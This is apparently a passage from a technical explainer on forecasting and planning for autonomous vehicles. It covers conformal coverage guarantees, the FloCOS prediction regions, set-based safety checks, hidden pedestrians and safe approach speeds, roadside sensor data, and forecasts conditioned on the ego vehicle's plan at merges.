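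The same idea works for a predicted occupancy grid. Systems often use a threshold to turn cell probabilities into "free" and "occupied". *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* (2026) points out, for maps of the present, that this step carries no guarantee. To choose a threshold with 90% coverage, engineers could go through the 99 scenes and note, for each one, the lowest probability that the forecast gave to a cell that turned out to be occupied. They would then use the tenth smallest of these values as the threshold and block every cell at or above it. This doesn't correct the probabilities, and it can't repair false zeros. If the forecast gave zero to an occupied cell in ten of the scenes, the threshold would be zero and the whole grid would be blocked.

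The guaranteed coverage is an average over scenes, so it may not hold in the scene at hand. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) states its guarantee as a probability over environments drawn from one distribution, and *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) assumes that the movements of other road users come from one distribution. As with calibration, good results in ordinary traffic can hide failures in dangerous cases. If near-collisions are rare, a region could fail in every one of them and still have 95% coverage overall.

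The guarantee also no longer holds when traffic differs from the recordings. *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that even a mild mismatch can compromise safety, and computes regions that allow for a certain amount of difference. The ego vehicle can cause such a mismatch itself. Binny and Dixit (2025) note in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that other road users respond when the ego vehicle drives more cautiously, so using the regions can make the recordings out of date.

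### FloCOS: smaller regions for the planner

A region's shape matters as well as its coverage. If a car may turn or go straight, one circle around both possibilities also blocks the free space between them. In a test on vehicle forecasts, *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) got much smaller regions by using three ellipses instead of one.

*FloCOS* learns such shapes directly. Its network takes one second of traffic history and a map, and predicts up to eight polygons, which may overlap, for every tenth of a second over the next two seconds. Together, each moment's polygons should contain the whole body of one chosen vehicle. One training penalty depends on the farthest the real vehicle sticks out of the combined region at any moment. Another depends on the region's area, because otherwise the network could avoid the first penalty by covering the whole road.

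The researchers tested it on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's dataset, with one chosen vehicle in each. A forecast counted as covering the vehicle only if the predicted region contained its whole body at all 20 steps. They then placed a simulated ego vehicle in each scene and had it plan around the predicted regions. It counted as completing the interaction if it got far enough without colliding, leaving the road or failing to find a path.

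| Method | Coverage over 2 s | Region's area relative to the vehicle | Interactions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets based on traffic rules | 83.3% | 8.59 | 3.1% |
| MTR | 88.2% | 3.76 | 47.4% |
| MTR with FORCE-OPT | 69.7% | 2.18 | 85.2% |
| DOS-Ellipse | 98.8% | 3.98 | 59.1% |
| FloCOS | 99.3% | 3.10 | 85.6% |

MTR is the trajectory model that Bouzidi and colleagues also tested. FORCE-OPT turns MTR's probabilities into compact regions, and DOS-Ellipse learns a single ellipse. FloCOS had the best coverage, but the difference between its 7 missed vehicles and DOS-Ellipse's 12 could be chance. FloCOS has a much clearer advantage over DOS-Ellipse in area and completed interactions. The FloCOS region averaged about 28 m² for a car that covers 9 m².

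Learning the region directly was important. When the researchers instead had a similar network predict the path of the car's centre and added a margin afterwards, coverage over two seconds fell to 66.1% and only 9.6% of interactions were completed.

The rule-based sets' poor coverage is surprising, because they are supposed to contain every permitted movement. Most of the misses came in the first second, when even hard acceleration moves a car only a few metres from its expected position. Extreme driving is therefore a less likely cause than lane boundaries, map errors or the way the researchers adapted the method. The result shows that a proof is of little use when its assumptions don't fit the data.

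The 3.1% completion rate is weaker evidence against set-based prediction than it seems, because the test ended a run when the planner found no path. A car with a fail-safe planner would have followed its last approved plan, braked if necessary and tried again.

A high completion rate doesn't prove that a method is safe. FORCE-OPT completed almost as many interactions as FloCOS, although nearly a third of the vehicles left the regions it predicted for them. A vehicle outside its predicted region causes a crash only if the ego vehicle is in the same place. The other cars also replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the ego vehicle.

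FloCOS's 99.3% was measured in tests and is not guaranteed to hold in other scenes. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%. The 99.3% also applies to one vehicle at a time. With ten vehicles around the ego vehicle and independent errors, at least one would leave its predicted region in about 7% of forecasts. FloCOS was also run on a small robot, which avoided another robot when they met head-on and when the other robot cut in. This shows that the method runs on real hardware, but it is only weak evidence of reliability.

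### Choosing with probabilities, checking with sets

Probabilistic forecasts and set-based checks can work together. Althoff and Magdici plan several seconds ahead using the likely movements of other road users, then apply the set-based check to the next short piece of the path and its fallback. In their simulation, a car in the next lane twice swerved towards the ego vehicle's lane. The first time, the planned path still passed the check, and the ego vehicle kept following it. The second time, the path failed the check, and the ego vehicle followed its fallback until it found a new safe path.

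Newer systems use the same arrangement. *SanDRA* (2025), in which a language model makes the driving decisions, uses likely trajectories to account for interaction and set-based predictions to ensure safety. On a motorway, its fallback can end with the car following the one ahead at a safe distance instead of stopping. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) lets the car act on an optimistic plan only if it has a fallback that is safe whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

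In 2020, Pek, Koschi and colleagues tested the same set-based check with different planners. Those that predicted the most likely movements of other traffic, the probabilistic part, needed less intervention than one that ignored all other traffic. The check kept even that planner from causing a collision in recordings of a left turn and of the jaywalking pedestrian. But at the junction the car sped up towards the conflict and then had to brake at up to 6 m/s², and with the pedestrian the check had to correct it constantly.

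A predicted occupancy grid could take over this planning role. If its probabilities were wrong, the car might brake more often or choose a slower route, but the check would still reject any path without a safe fallback. The check has no backup, so an error in its assumed limits could lead to a crash.

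## What about road users who are hidden, or who react to the vehicle?

A pedestrian behind a parked van doesn't appear in a list of detected road users. A network that forecasts from such a list can give the road in front of the van an occupancy probability near zero, even if someone is about to step out. Forecasts can also go wrong when other drivers respond to the ego vehicle, for example by letting it merge.

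### Behind the parked van

A grid of the current scene can mark cells as unknown when the sensors can't see them. Andersson and Hellring (2025), in *Risk assessment for autonomous vehicles in occluded areas*, describe radar grids that mark the cells behind an occupied cell this way. If a system then treats unknown cells as free, it ignores road users who may be hidden there.

Mahjourian and colleagues trained a second version of their network to predict what they call speculative occupancy. The network and its inputs are the same, but the labels include only road users who appear later but were absent from the past observations. From these cases, the network learns where people and cars tend to emerge, such as around corners or at the edge of the sensors' range.

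The speculative scores are lower overall than the scores for visible road users, but they rise with time while the others fall. Mahjourian and colleagues explain that in most scenes nobody emerges in the first moments, so early appearances are hard to predict. Later, the ego vehicle and others move and reveal hidden areas, which the network can anticipate. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, because AUC tends to increase as new road users occupy more cells.

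Mahjourian and colleagues left the use of speculative occupancy in planning to future work. One difficulty is that the probabilities are usually small. A 0.1% chance that someone steps out is far below the 2% threshold in the earlier braking example. But slowing down gently does much less harm than an emergency stop. If it does a hundredth of the harm and also prevents the crash, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and slowing down is worthwhile.

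### Phantom road users and approach speed

A more cautious method is to assume that someone is in the hidden area. The system places an imaginary "phantom" road user at the edge of the visible area and plans as if it might come out. Andersson and Hellring use a map to place phantoms where real road users are likely to emerge, then predict a path for each and mark the cells it could reach. The method found plausible phantoms and paths in four real scenes and two synthetic ones, but they assessed the results only qualitatively. They warn that unrealistic phantoms would make a car drive too cautiously, which can cause accidents because other drivers don't expect it.

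Phantoms mainly affect how fast the car can approach. Suppose a van hides a pedestrian crossing until the car is *d* = 10 metres away. The car takes *t* = 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at *b* = 8 m/s². It can stop before the crossing if

v·t + v² / (2b) ≤ d,

so its highest safe speed is

v = −bt + √(b²t² + 2bd) = 9.3 m/s,

or 33 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car would need 19 metres to stop and would reach the crossing at 43 km/h.

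This covers someone who is already on the crossing when it comes into view. A pedestrian could also step out when the car is closer. If the pedestrian needs *T* seconds to reach the car's path, the car must either stop in time or get its front past the crossing first. One of the two is always possible if

v ≤ 2b · (T − t).

If the phantom pedestrian has to cover 1.5 metres, the limit for the car is 39 km/h at a walking speed of 1.27 m/s but only 2 km/h at a running speed of 2.80 m/s. The limit therefore depends heavily on the speed assumed for the phantom, and both speeds occur in the tests of *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

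That paper trains a model to copy a rule-based driver. The driver brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to 4 m/s (14 km/h) before reaching the obstruction. From 50 km/h, it has to start braking about 44 metres ahead. By the formula above, 4 m/s is slow enough for pedestrians moving at up to 2 m/s. The driver approaches the same way in paired scenes where it doesn't need to stop, so the model learns to slow down for the obstruction itself.

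*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also adjusts speed rather than the path, as expert drivers usually do. It calculates a speed range from the vehicles that might be in the hidden area, ignoring any that couldn't reach the planned path within the forecast period.

Slowing down early also avoids sudden interventions. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* compares three versions of a planner on a road with a blind crest. The first ignores hidden vehicles, and the second adds a safety filter that checks for them. The third slows down before the crest, so it can stop for a stationary vehicle on the other side without the filter having to intervene. In *OcclusionCBF* (2026), a small robot approached a blind crossing where a wall hid another robot. It reacted too late and crashed when it used an ordinary safety filter, but it steered away before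 detecting the other robot when the filter accounted for hidden obstacles. These tests show how the methods work but cover too few situations to measure how often the methods prevent crashes.

A system can be less cautious if it remembers what it has seen. If the space behind the van was visible and empty one second ago, a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s can be no more than 2 metres into it. Schörner (2025), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with respect to Uncertainties and Incomplete Knowledge*, tracks hidden areas over time and develops a planner that accounts for what the car will be able to see later. At a blind junction, such a planner can factor in that moving forward slowly will give the car a better view.

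### Using sensors at the roadside

Another sensor may already see behind the van. *V2X-WAM*, a driving model from September 2026 that uses vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, combines data from the cameras and laser scanners of the car and a roadside unit. The unit compresses what it detects into messages totalling 98,400 bytes a second, about a tenth of what UniMM-V2X, the strongest earlier model in the comparison, uses.

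The researchers trained and tested the model on recordings from 95 real traffic scenes, and also retrained it without some of its parts. The table gives averages over forecasts of one, two and three seconds. The path error is the distance from the human driver's path.

| Version | Path error | Collisions | Overlap of predicted and actual occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's own sensors only | 1.11 m | 0.05% | 19.80% |
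| Roadside data without reliability weighting | 1.22 m | 0.10% | 22.15% |
| Forecast not conditioned on the planned path | 1.15 m | 0.02% | 23.02% |
| Complete model | 0.97 m | 0.01% | 23.07% |

Roadside data improved both the forecast and the plan, but only when the model learned how much weight to give them. The complete model gives them less weight where they seem unreliable or when the two sets of sensors recorded at different times. Without this weighting, adding roadside data still improved the occupancy forecast but made the planned paths worse.

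UniMM-V2X had an average collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.01% for V2X-WAM. These rates are too low to show much, because the whole dataset has a little over 15,000 frames and 0.01% of that is one or two frames. The tests also replayed recordings, and the scores don't separate hidden road users from visible ones. Li and colleagues' CoSel experiments give more direct evidence, because adding roadside sensors made the model's zero-risk predictions more reliable.

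Roadside sensors help only where they are installed. Andersson and Hellring point out that systems in which road users report their own positions miss anyone without a device, and that any communication link can be attacked. So a car still needs a safe approach speed for places where it receives no data.

### Why a planner can wait for ever at a merge

The Ingolstadt grids leave out the ego vehicle, but its movements can affect what other road users do. When a car starts to merge, the driver behind the gap may slow down to let it in.

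A forecast made before the ego vehicle has chosen a path averages over everything it might do. For a cell in the gap,

P(occupied) = Σₐ P(a) · P(occupied | a),

where *a* is an action of the ego vehicle. Suppose that cars in this position moved over in 20% of the recordings. When they did, the other driver closed the gap 10% of the time. When they stayed in their lane, the other driver always closed it. The forecast is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82.

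This number is perfectly calibrated on the recordings, but it doesn't help the planner decide whether to merge. If the planner rejects gaps with an occupancy probability above 0.2, the car stays in its lane. The other driver has no reason to slow down and closes the gap, as predicted. The next driver does the same, so in steady traffic the car never merges. Roboticists call this the frozen-robot problem.

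A more accurate forecast of the same kind would not help. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) notes that ordinary forecasts work well in many conditions but fail at dense merges. Most benchmarks still test forecasts that ignore the ego vehicle's plan, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*.

### One forecast for each plan

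The planner needs the probability of occupancy given a particular action, P(occupied | *a*), which is 0.1 for merging in this example. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) trains a network to make such conditional predictions by sometimes including the future trajectories of some road users in its input. Drive-OccWorld's forecasts also depend on the ego vehicle's actions.

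*HYPE* (Yu, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to occupancy grids. Its planner proposes three trajectories and draws each one onto a series of grids, which a convolutional network uses to forecast the other traffic for the next three seconds. The planner then searches for small improvements to each trajectory, scoring them by essentially the rule that Nadarajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, plus a penalty for departing from the original trajectory.

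HYPE uses ten grids per second, each with 400 × 400 cells, so each proposal needs 4.8 million values. Three proposals need 14.4 million, and 24 would need 115 million.

*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by assuming that other drivers respond to the general manoeuvre and not to its exact details. Its planner selects five different manoeuvres, makes one forecast for each and then adjusts each trajectory without updating its forecast. Because the forecast may not be valid for a trajectory far from the original, a penalty keeps the adjusted one close to it. INTERACT predicts trajectories instead of grids, but a grid-based planner could use the same method.

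### Closed-loop comparisons

INTERACT compares different forecasts within the same planner. The tests use nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, in which other vehicles react to the ego vehicle. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Forecast | Score, difficult scenes | Score, lane changes | Progress, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, conditioned on the plan | 85.4 | 89.1 | 80.3 |
| Learned, not conditioned | 85.5 | 84.7 | 74.2 |
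| Constant velocity | 84.1 | 85.3 | 78.3 |

Conditioning made no real difference in the general set of difficult scenes. In the lane-change scenes, it raised the score by 4.4 points, mostly because the car made more progress. None of the three versions caused a collision in these scenes. The unconditioned network even made less progress than the constant-velocity version, perhaps because it had learned that gaps usually close. But there were only 30 lane-change scenes, so a few of them could account for much of the difference.

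HYPE had a collision rate of 0.5% in 200 reactive scenes, or about one collision. The rate was 2.5% for DTPP, an earlier planner that also uses conditioned forecasts, and 1.5% for PDM-Closed, which assumes constant velocity. PDM-Closed still had a slightly higher overall score (0.915 versus 0.913 for HYPE). These planners also generate their candidate paths differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning.

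Some planners do not perform better with a perfect forecast. In Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues' *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), the planner DTPP scored 37.3 on a set of unusual, interactive scenes when it used its own forecasts. Its score fell to 25.1 when it was given perfect knowledge of how the simulated traffic would respond. One possible reason is that DTPP had learned to rate possible plans using its own imperfect forecasts. The range of plans a planner considers also matters, because knowing that another driver would yield helps only if merging is one of them. In the same scenes, giving another planner 60 varied candidate plans instead of 15 raised its score from 42.0 to 63.7.

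In all of these closed-loop tests, the simulated cars follow a formula that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, so they generally brake once the ego vehicle is in front of them. Human drivers may instead accelerate to close the gap or fail to notice the merging car. The tests therefore can't show how safe it is to rely on people to give way.

### Counting on others to give way

A conditioned forecast can be too optimistic because drivers choose when to merge. Suppose half of all drivers yield to a merging car and half don't. In the recordings, people merge only after they see the other driver slowing down, so the other driver yields in every recorded merge. A network trained on these recordings may predict that drivers always yield. If the planner relies on this prediction and merges without waiting for the other driver to slow down, that driver won't yield half the time.

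The network has learned how likely a driver is to yield when another vehicle was observed to merge, but the planner needs to know how merging would affect that driver. Confusing the two can make a conditioned forecast look better in tests. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), forecasts became more accurate when the network received the ego vehicle's recorded future path. But that path partly reflects what the other drivers did, so the improvement doesn't show that the network can predict how they would respond to a different path.

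Simulation comes closer to estimating the effect of an action. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) uses a learned driver model for every vehicle, replaces one car's actions and observes how the others respond. INTERACT works similarly. It predicts half a second at a time and replaces the ego vehicle's predicted step with the planned one, so the other vehicles respond only to what has already happened. HYPE instead gives its network the entire plan at once, so even the forecast for the first moment can depend on where the ego vehicle will be three seconds later.

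Predicting step by step doesn't completely solve the problem. Once the ego vehicle starts to merge, the network may still predict that the other driver will yield, because people in the recordings started merging only in front of drivers who yielded. The data may not include the wave or flash of headlights those drivers used to signal that it was safe.

Recordings also contain very few crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested models that generate video of the road ahead for a given ego path, starting them from footage taken up to two seconds before real crashes. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, often generated a future without a collision. A model trained on both ordinary driving and crash videos predicted the collisions more faithfully and rarely predicted false ones.

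Planners make this optimism worse because they look for the plan with the best forecast. If each of 20 dangerous plans has an independent 5% chance of looking safe by mistake, there is a 64% chance that at least one does, and the planner may choose it. *SAFER* (2026) describes this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, and notes that the overrated plans are typically ones the training data doesn't cover. Similarly, when INTERACT was tested without the penalty for moving away from the original trajectory, the car made more progress, but the share of difficult scenes in which it kept a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 percentage points.

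A conditioned forecast should therefore still include the possibility that the other driver won't yield. *BirdDreams* (2026), another video model, generates different futures for the same ego manoeuvre, some with a collision and some without. In the merging example, the planner can begin moving over because the other driver has a 90% chance of yielding. It still needs a way back into its own lane in case the other driver keeps going, and the set-based check can test that escape without assuming that anyone will yield.
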